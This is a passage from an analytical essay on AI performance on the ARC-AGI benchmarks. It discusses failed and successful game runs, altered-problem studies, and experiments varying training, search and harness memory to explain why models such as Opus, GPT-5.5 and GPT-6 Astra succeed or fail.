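ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works. It had expected models to need more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. This efficiency makes it unlikely that Astra wins by trying actions more or less at random. Astra's notes also suggest that it builds a model of each game. In a game with coloured parts that grow, shrink and rotate, it invented a compact shorthand for their lengths, the positions of the controls and the order of its planned moves.

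A model that takes few actions may still search a great deal. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model could consider thousands of plans before making a move. People's thinking didn't count either, but they had limited time. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. These prices measure different things, but they suggest that Astra's short sequences of moves took a lot of computation.

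### Problems that nobody had solved

An open mathematical problem has no known solution for a model to have memorised, whereas somebody at ARC Prize knows the solution to every hidden game. OpenAI's Sol had solved an open problem before it scored 7.8% on the games, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the newer model with helping to solve others. Faisal mentions two further results from 2026. One is OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. The other is Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

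These proofs show that AI models can do more than repeat answers from their training data, but the models may still have relied on relevant training, since they can draw on a vast literature of methods and partial results. Mathematics also suits search, because a model can often check whether a step is valid before going on.

The ARC Prize team similarly argues that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It also says this work takes the same abilities as the games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Sol's low score on the games is hard to reconcile with the second claim, unless the score was largely due to the harness.

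ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. The test will focus on invention, meaning problems that require coming up with a new idea, not just applying known ones. This is the fifth kind of novelty, which the earlier ARC tests didn't set out to measure.

### What a score can show

A high score on hidden games shows that a model and its harness together can discover rules and goals nobody gave them, but not that they could do the same in less structured settings. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and it doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

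A score alone also doesn't show how much the model had practised. The public games have been available since March, and a developer could have generated thousands of similar ones for training. *ARC-AGI-3* says that official scores should go to general-purpose models without special preparation, but ARC Prize can inspect a company's answers much more easily than its training data. Such practice would help less because the hidden games differ from the public ones, but it could still help.

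It is also unclear which change caused the rise from Sol to Astra, a problem much like the one in the brain-imaging studies. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on both the initial and later stages of training. The model may have learned more concepts, become better at searching for plans, developed a more general way of sharing information between its parts, or done all three.

Comparing a model's scores on different tests is more informative. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. The list doesn't give the harnesses used, and differences between them may account for some of this gap. Even so, the ability to infer rules from examples is not enough for ARC-AGI-3's games. Inkling might lack experience with interactive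 tasks, explore badly, lose track of what it has found, or fail to make an early discovery available to its later planning, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

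## What failed runs and altered problems show

Researchers can investigate why a model scored badly by reading its reasoning alongside its moves, or by changing a problem it can solve and checking whether it can solve the new version. Neither method shows directly whether information spread through the model, but both can provide evidence against explanations that the score alone doesn't rule out.

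### 160 runs by two models

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, covers 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both models had scored below 1% on the hidden games. ARC Prize's staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They call one mistake the dominant pattern but don't report how often each mistake occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in its ordinary runs, so the comments on it come from extra runs that prompted it to describe how it understood the game, which may have changed how it played.

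The main mistake was identifying what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a picture shown in the top left corner by turning a container of paint the right way round and then dipping it. Opus had identified the key that turned the container by step 4 and the key that poured the paint by step 6. It never combined these facts into a plan for copying the picture, and it scored 0%.

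The models also misidentified new games as old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The game ls20 is about combinations of keys, but GPT-5.5 identified it as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its guess that the object in the middle might be the ball, and adds that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake. The study didn't test that claim, and people may well think of Breakout too, then drop the idea when they see that nothing bounces.

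Sometimes a model finished a level without working out the rules. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level was forgiving enough to be completed without discovering this. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on each target and never recovered.

The Breakout mistake fits the data explanation best. The training data had included a game that looked similar, much as ChatGPT's had included a different version of the riddle about steel and feathers. Norman and Shallice would add that nothing suppressed the familiar routine.

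The mistake in ka59 is harder to blame on lost memory or missing broadcast. Opus carried its theory about clicking from one level to the next, and the theory guided its later moves, so it was available in some form to whatever chose them. Opus went wrong because the theory was false and Opus didn't check it.

The two models also failed differently. Opus settled on a theory early and kept it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

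In terms of Dehaene's 1998 simulation, GPT-5.5 behaved like a workspace in which no pattern stays dominant for long, and Opus like one in which the first dominant pattern persists. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the models had more trouble selecting an idea than broadcasting it. In the simulation, a wrong answer broke up the current pattern. The games give no such signal until a level ends, so even the simulated workspace would have had little feedback to correct it.

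A search problem would produce similar failures. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that wrote a small program to imitate each game and tested its plans on that program. It did well on some games and failed almost completely on others, possibly because it had committed too early to one wrong program. The paper suggests having several agents build rival programs while only one agent makes moves in the game. That would help a system like Opus, but GPT-5.5 already had plenty of candidates and needed a better way to choose among them.

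### Why Opus never used the paint

Of these failures, the one in cd82 looks most like missing broadcast. Opus had learned what both keys did, and the picture it had to copy was on the board. Turning a container before dipping it requires no unusual concept, so missing knowledge doesn't obviously explain the failure. Opus had the separate pieces of information but didn't combine them. People showed much the same pattern in Sackur and Dehaene's experiment, where they could add two to a masked digit or compare it with five but could hardly do both in succession.

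Nor is it likely that the early observations had dropped out of the record. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell and no other text, the history could hold

175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42 boards.

If the limit was the same in May, Opus's observations from steps 4 and 6 stayed in view for many moves, though perhaps not for the 42 this calculation allows. The limit could matter more in other games. In cn04, Opus found the right way to rotate and place a shape at step 23, but by step 60 it was following meaningless signs of progress. In ar25, it identified the mirrored movement at step 4 but did not discover until step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, and by then the early boards were long out of view.

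But the harness also discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was examining. The model could see only its past moves and brief notes about them, so it had to work out the game again after every move.

If the harness treated Opus the same way, the replay is misleading. A researcher who reads the thoughts from steps 4 and 6 one after the other will wonder why Opus didn't connect them, but Opus may never have had both in its context. OpenAI's explanation concerns a different model, and the company has an interest in a better score. But the explanation is plausible, and Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history.

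A wrong idea about the goal could also produce the same replay. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game related to sand or to Flood-It, a game about filling a board with one colour. A player who believes that has no reason to track which way the container faces. The plan would then be wrong even if every part of the system had access to what the keys do. Opus may also have pursued the wrong goal in cd82, as it did in cn04, where it tried to make whole shapes overlap.

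Researchers could help separate these possibilities by stopping the game after step 6, giving the model a short note on what both keys do, and asking for a plan. If the model then turned the container and dipped it, lost memory probably caused the earlier failure. If it failed, they could add a sentence stating the goal. If it still failed, but could carry out each step when told to, that would be much stronger evidence for missing broadcast than any of the replays.

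### The notes GPT-6 Astra kept

GPT-6 Astra's successful runs contain the kind of connection that Opus failed to make. ARC Prize published some of the notes that Astra chose to carry forward. These two come from s5i5, the game with coloured parts that grow, shrink and rotate:

```
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The first line records where the controls are. For example, selecting the cell at (39,4) shortens the part with colour 9, and selecting (59,11) lengthens the part with colour 14. The second line is a plan to lengthen part 8, pull back part 10 and then shorten part 8 again. In another game, wa30, Astra recorded the turn, its position, the direction it faced, and that it was carrying nothing.

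Opus had also recorded what its controls did, but Astra wrote down an order in which to use them as well. Such notes can serve as both a workspace and a memory, and a compact notation makes plans easier to compare, so search and memory explain the notes just as well as broadcast does. The notes may even be a result of Astra's understanding rather than a cause of it.

Other models had written similar notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, less than three months after ARC Prize described Opus 4.7 getting lost in a mirror game. Yet Opus 5 scored only 30.2%, so writing algebra does not guarantee success. Astra did much better when the harness also kept its hidden reasoning, which suggests that its notes left out something useful. Researchers could test how much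 the notes contribute by deleting or scrambling them halfway through a game while leaving everything else in place.

### Familiar problems with a detail changed

Altered problems test whether a model has learned a method or only a familiar version of it. In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave language models counterfactual variants of common tasks, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. GPT-4 was much less accurate in base 9, although the procedure is the same except for when to carry. GSM-Symbolic (2024) changed details such as names and numbers in school mathematics problems. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites it as evidence that such small changes could disrupt a model's performance.

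These results favour the data explanation, because the altered problems required almost no new combination of operations. But they come from models several generations old, and a person used to base 10 would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on longer versions of familiar puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, this meant adding more discs. According to The Decoder, the models failed as the puzzles became more complex and, oddly, reasoned less.

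Critics replied that some of this failure came from the test. A tower with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. A model can use the right method and still reach its output limit before finishing the answer. The critics also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. A taller tower is a weak test of novelty, because the same rule, found in many textbooks, solves a tower of any height. Failure on tall towers fits the search-and-memory explanation, or a limit on output, better than it fits a lack of broadcast.

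A more recent study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), changed only the appearance of ARC puzzles by replacing the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "?". The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

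Every puzzle kept its rule, and the original digits were arbitrary. A model that lacked broadcast or searched too little should therefore have done equally badly with both sets of symbols. The drop points to training on the usual format, though unusual symbols may also be harder for a language model to process. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the easier puzzles, so familiarity with the digits explains only part of its ability. Repeating the test on newer models such as GPT-6.2 would be worthwhile.

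There is more direct evidence of training on ARC puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell note that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set. Chollet and colleagues concluded from the colour names in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that ARC data were well represented in that model. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, openly made heavy use of artificial puzzles.

### Right answers from unintended rules

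Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, which ran the symbol test, also tested whether models solve puzzles using the rules the puzzle designers intended. In the main part of the 2025 study, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection of fairly easy ARC-style puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". The models had to produce each grid and state the rule behind it, and the researchers judged each rule by hand.

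One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This worked for every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. With a text version of the puzzles and access to programming tools, o3 solved 76%, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

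This comparison has weaknesses. People saw coloured pictures, while the models read numbers, which lend themselves to numerical shortcuts. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. Still, we'd expect a rule like Gemini's from a system that has learned a lot about sorting numbers and less about objects, and a lack of broadcast gives us no reason to expect it.

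The results with pictures seem to fit the missing-broadcast explanation better, but misreading the pictures could also explain them. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini the figures were 24% and 6%. The rule might never have reached the process that fills in the grid. But Beger and colleagues found that the models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, and filling in a whole grid requires seeing it more exactly than describing the rule does.

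*PotARCin* took this further with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether other pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before"

The three models named here solved 84–89% of the 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way. The five models in the study succeeded at all five tasks on only 21–58% of those puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new ones.

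Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 85% chance of success at each would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The new puzzles also seem harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. Only two or three team members tried each puzzle, and they just had to produce the output grid, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five tasks.

*PotARCin* claims that models often contradict a rule they have already written correctly as a program. The researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, so the program could not have influenced the other answers. The contradictions therefore may not mean that the rule was present in one part of the system and unavailable to the others, since a person who lost all memory between questions might contradict herself too.

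The figure behind the claim is also less dramatic than it sounds. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles, but low agreement is expected because a wrong answer can hardly match a correct program. Some did agree because the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, and such a program can still go wrong on other grids. The result does show that most of these mistakes didn't come from one misunderstood rule that the model applied consistently.

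Researchers could test for broadcast by leaving the model's program in the conversation and asking the model to judge new examples. If its judgments still contradicted its program, even though it could follow a program someone else wrote, its rule would seem not to reach the part of the computation that makes the judgments.

### Solving one version but not the next

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles, made by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action such as recolouring them. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

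A model that completely lacked a concept should usually fail on all ten grids. Partial success suggests that it had part of the rule, or found a shortcut that sometimes worked. Some weaknesses were specific to particular concepts, as the data explanation predicts. Qwen solved 83% of the test grids about centres but only 33% of those about counting and 36% of those about "same or different". The puzzles showed counts as coloured stripes laid over the grid, an unusual format that may have been part of the difficulty.

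The researchers also compared Qwen's internal activity across puzzles after it had read the three examples. In 73% of comparisons in one of the middle layers, puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving, produced more similar activity than puzzles with different actions (chance was 50%). Matching the puzzles for visual features lowered this only to 72%. The model therefore seems to represent an action like "recolour" similarly across puzzles that otherwise have little in common.

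A workspace could combine this sort of building block with others. But Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles. They suggest testing this by shifting the model's internal activity towards another action and checking whether its answer changes to match.

They also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It solved 18% of the test grids with three examples of each rule and 77% with 24. Much of this network's difficulty came from having too few examples, and it improved without an added workspace. But people usually need only the original three, possibly because they have a general ability to combine known ideas.

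### Misreading the picture

By late 2026, many of the simple mistakes that models still made were visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people should find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

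The five best models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these figures reflect the mistakes that remain, not how often models fail in ordinary use.

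If a model misreads the steam, its later reasoning starts from an error. Better broadcast would only spread that error. More reasoning wouldn't help much either unless it made the model look again, and even that can fail. *TuringSpace* (2026), a test with interactive picture puzzles, describes models that form a wrong belief and then report seeing something on the screen that supports it. Most often, they look again and repeat the first misreading. They also make unsupported claims about how puzzles of this kind usually work, rather like GPT-5.5 with its bricks and paddle.

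Some visual errors could still be failures of broadcast. The part of a model that processes the image might detect which mugs are steaming without passing this on to the part that writes the answer. Researchers can't distinguish this from a failure to detect the steam by looking at the wrong answer alone, so they would need to check whether they can read the correct count from the model's internal activity. If they can, the model had the information but it didn't reach the answer.

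Misread pictures can't explain the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 either, because the models received each board as numbers. Opus had correctly detected the turning container and the pouring paint.

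## Experiments that changed training, search and memory

The most direct way to find out why a system fails is to change only one part of it and see whether the failure goes away. Researchers have tried this with training, search and memory, though they often changed more than one thing at once. They also ran many of the tests on public puzzles, which may have been in the models' training data.

The table gives the main comparisons. "Hidden" refers to ARC Prize's semi-private sets.

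| What changed | System | Puzzles | Before | After | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training and many candidate answers | A network with 50 million weights | ARC-AGI-1, public | 9.0% | 47.75% | Its developers |
| Training on all the puzzles together, not one at a time | A small network by mvakde | ARC-AGI-1, public | 20% | 44% | Its developer |
| A loop that checks and revises answers | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 31% | 54% | ARC Prize |
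| The Schema harness | Claude Fable 5 | ARC-AGI-3, public | 58.7% | 99.2% | Schema's developers |
| Two memory settings | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Provider Adapter in place of the Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | ARC-AGI-3, hidden | 62.7% | 98.6% | ARC Prize |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three other systems with at least 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but ARC Prize doesn't verify scores on public sets.

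### Practising on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes a model's weights for each new puzzle. If a network with some practice at grid puzzles gets an unfamiliar one with three examples, its weights change again for that puzzle.

1. The program makes extra examples by turning, mirroring and recolouring the three pairs of grids. A grid has eight orientations, so with ten colour schemes the three pairs become 3 × 8 × 10 = 240.
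2. The network predicts the "after" grid for each "before" grid, and the program measures the errors.
3. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times.
4. The adjusted network answers the test puzzle, often in several orientations and colour schemes. The program turns the answers back and picks the most common one.

According to Chollet and colleagues, the winners of both the 2024 and the 2025 ARC contests relied on test-time training. *arc tiny transformer models*, a published set of small networks, includes one with 50 million weights. Its reported score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was 9.0% when it answered each puzzle once and 47.75% after test-time training. In the second case, it also produced 128 candidates for each puzzle and could submit two answers, so part of the gain may come from search.

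The slow learning rule in Dehaene's 1998 simulation strengthened the direct connections that a task needed, and this method does roughly the same for one puzzle. If the missing-broadcast explanation is right, the network had to build a special connection for each puzzle because it had no general way to combine what it knew, whereas if the data explanation is right, the examples supplied a rule that training had left out. Researchers could test between these explanations by keeping the adjusted weights and giving the network a puzzle that combines the same operations in another order.

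### Small networks that learn only from ARC puzzles

Some newer networks learn only from ARC puzzles, never from text, and have well under 100 million weights. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) contrasts them with the 2024 contest entries, which had 1 to 7 billion weights and began with general training.

The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a block of working numbers. It updates the numbers several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft using the numbers. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

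The working numbers are a little like a workspace, since every revision draws on them. But a network without the repeated cycle can do about as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde describes training an ordinary small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. mvakde also argues that the Tiny Recursive Model's stated size of 7 million weights is misleading, because its embeddings, the tables of numbers that stand for its inputs, contain at least 100 million more.

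A similar lesson may apply to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier network inspired by the brain. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes the excitement over its claimed 41% on ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 2.0% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so a brain-inspired design does not guarantee flexibility.

mvakde also changed parts of the transformer one at a time. When it trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. This supports the data explanation, because the other puzzles had different rules but shared some of the same concepts. However, the score also fell to 24% when mvakde simplified how the network represented positions on the grid, and to 24% when it no longer had a separate set of numbers for each puzzle. A network can have the right data and still fail because its way of representing a problem hides the pattern.

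CompressARC goes further and learns from a single puzzle, starting with only 76,000 random weights. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the principle that a rule that compresses the examples well probably generalises. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. A system can therefore solve about one in five of these puzzles without earlier experience of others, although CompressARC's designers built in useful assumptions about grids.

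Both mvakde's transformer and the Tiny Recursive Model did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles tend to need several rules or steps. That is the pattern we'd expect if they could perform single operations but not combine them. It is also what ordinary errors would produce. If a network gets each step right 45% of the time and a puzzle has three steps, it solves

0.45³ ≈ 9%

of the puzzles, even if every result passes perfectly from one step to the next. The steps of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle needn't be as hard as a whole ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, so this is only an illustration, but a steep drop on longer problems is weak evidence of missing broadcast.

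### Writing a program, checking it and trying again

Search can raise a score without changing the model's weights. In a typical refinement loop, a language model writes a program that might turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Other software runs the program on the examples and reports where the output is wrong. The model revises the program, and this repeats until a program passes or the budget runs out.

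Even a model that rarely has the right idea can succeed this way. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the right program, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 63% for 100 attempts and over 99.9% for 1,000. But if the model lacks a concept that the program needs, the 1% becomes zero and more attempts achieve nothing. This is where the search-and-memory explanation and the data explanation part ways.

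In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle, and ARC Prize confirmed a score of 43% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Poetiq's software allows a cleaner comparison because the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, was tested with and without it. With the software, the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Gemini must already have had the concepts needed for many of the puzzles it failed without the software. Chollet and colleagues add that such refinement loops still need a model with enough knowledge of the subject.

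Poetiq's result counts against a simple version of the missing-broadcast explanation, in which a model without a workspace can't solve new problems however often it tries. A more careful version is still possible, because the workspace in Dehaene's simulation also generated candidates and discarded the ones that failed, and a refinement loop does this from outside the model.

### The Schema harness

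Schema applies the same idea to games, where the system has to choose its own examples by acting. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which the model writes a program to imitate the game:

predicted next board = P(stored state, current board, action)

The harness first replays every past move through P and lists each prediction that doesn't match what happened. The model revises P until the list is empty, then searches for a plan inside P, where it can try moves without making them in the real game. The harness then carries out the plan in the real game one action at a time and cancels the remaining actions as soon as a prediction fails.

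For example, in ls20, the game that GPT-5.5 mistook for Breakout, a version of P might predict that a key will stay orange when the player crosses a certain cell. If the key turns blue, the harness stops and reports the wrong prediction to the model, which adds a rule about colour changes.

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games and finished them all. In Claude Code, a general tool for programmers that also let it keep notes and run programs, it scored 58.7% and finished 14. Schema also raised other models' scores. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which analyses people and models playing these games, warns that comparisons between harnesses don't measure the causal effect of adding one. Its own set of Schema runs by Claude models mixes 14 games played by Opus 4.8 with 11 by the stronger Fable 5, whereas the 99.2% score comes from Fable 5 playing all 25.

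Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema with parts removed. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and the ten public games in which people needed the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying past moves to check the program | 62.3% |
| Without planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| With a description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checking predictions during play | 52.4% |

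The prose version is the most relevant to broadcast. Later steps could read the prose as well as the program, so the 14-point loss can't be due to availability alone. One advantage of a program is that the harness can run it. In level 5 of cn04, the version with prose repeatedly reconsidered how the pieces connect and took 1,219 actions, while complete Schema enumerated the possible arrangements and took 279.

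Removing the checks during play reduced performance the most. In one level of ls20, the model's plan relied on reusing a refuelling station. Its prediction failed, but it continued with the plan for another 42 actions and ran out of energy. Because the games give little feedback within a level, Schema produces its own error signal by predicting every move. This resembles Norman and Shallice's supervisory system at least as much as it resembles broadcast.

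### How much the harness contributes

A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's staff put as much human understanding as they could into their own "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games.

Schema's tools are more general than that. Zeng and colleagues also tried it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema, so Schema made less difference when Astra could reason for longer.

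Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, found something similar. He had designed the earlier system that imitated ARC-AGI-3 games in code, and he compared four versions on the public games to learn which parts of it mattered. The simplest only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a working program, the third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth had to reproduce every past board exactly. All four could write short scripts at any time.

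The full version always scored highest, but its lead over plain text ranged from 2 to 13 points. Requiring a program without the checks lowered the scores of the better model, GPT-5.5, for example from 58.9% to 51.2% at high effort. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 helped much more than using the full version, raising the plain-text score from 34.2% to 58.9%.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the plain-text version finished every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model had scored 13.3% on those games in the official harness. It could solve them when it had persistent files and a way to run code. But OpenAI released Sol after the games became public, so its training data may have included some of them. Rodionov tried to reduce that risk by hiding the games' names and blocking web searches.

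Some models build these tools for themselves. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a harness that gives a model a complete, searchable log of its moves and little else. In one game, Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed the log and tested the model's own program against it. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which won first place in the 2026 contest's first mid-season award, found that hand-made tools made its model worse.

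### Keeping what the model has worked out

In its July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning after each move and replaced old history with a summary (compaction). With both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI reported only the combined effect. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, separated the two, starting with a much simpler task. A model saw a fact early in an episode and had to choose it from ten options many steps later. In one condition, the harness deleted the early steps before the model had to choose. The model was then right in all 200 episodes if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 (7.5%) if it couldn't, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing.

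That result is unsurprising, because a model can't use a fact that is no longer available. In a third, more informative condition, the harness still deleted old steps but also instructed the model to repeat any information to be carried forward. The model's notes contained the needed fact in only 21.5% of episodes, but it answered correctly in all of those, which places the difficulty in selecting what to keep.

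Lencevicius then ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public ARC-AGI-3 games and changed the harness step by step.

| What the harness did | ft09 | sb26 | r11l | cd82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted old turns, invited notes (Standard) | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summarised old turns, invited notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarised old turns, no invitation | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
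| Summarised old turns, kept private reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes closed most of the gap without any private reasoning. But each number comes from one run, and scores vary a lot between runs. Two attempts at ft09 with the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. The 18.1 in the third row replaced the 71.4 that an earlier run had scored before a technical failure. Using the 71.4 instead would raise the row's average to 49.7. Lencevicius also chose these games partly because the published gap between the harnesses was large.

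One of them is cd82, where Gemini's score rose from 6.9 to 73.0 when the harness kept more of its work. In the same game, Opus 4.7 learned how to turn the container and pour the paint but never combined the two facts into a plan. That failure had looked like the best candidate for missing broadcast. Gemini's result makes lost memory the more likely explanation, although Opus is a different model and may have failed for another reason.

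If the search-and-memory explanation is right, better memory should help more on long tasks. In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games, the Standard harness cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached (levels 1 and 2) and 15 of 26 later ones (level 4 onwards). The Provider Adapter cleared 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 later ones. Its advantage grew from 11 percentage points to 26, which fits the prediction, but the early levels left little room for improvement. The Provider Adapter multiplied the odds of clearing a level by about 3.2 early and 3.9 later, so Lencevicius is right to treat the evidence for a growing advantage as weak.

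### GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning turned down

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with both harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort. These tests are the best evidence about memory, because ARC Prize ran them itself and the games weren't public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
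| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The score more than triples between low and maximum effort with the Standard harness, but barely changes with the Provider Adapter, where scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a difference. This is probably because Astra used much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness to work out things it had already worked out. On the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

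The bottom row is puzzling because the Provider Adapter adds 61.5 points even with reasoning set to none. If Astra does no private reasoning at that setting, there should be none to preserve. ARC Prize doesn't specify what the preserved reasoning state contains in that case.

The gain has at least two possible explanations. The setting may really switch private reasoning off, in which case the gain must come from compaction and from the harness passing back Astra's visible replies and past actions. Lencevicius's results make this plausible, because summaries helped Gemini a great deal without its private reasoning. Or Astra may still produce some hidden state at this setting, which the harness keeps. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many hidden tokens Astra produced and what its summaries contained.

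Oddly, Astra also does twice as well in the Standard harness with private reasoning turned off as with low reasoning effort. Perhaps it does more of its reasoning in its visible replies when private reasoning is off. The harness keeps those replies but discards private reasoning. If so, the 35.2% score still reflects some reasoning.

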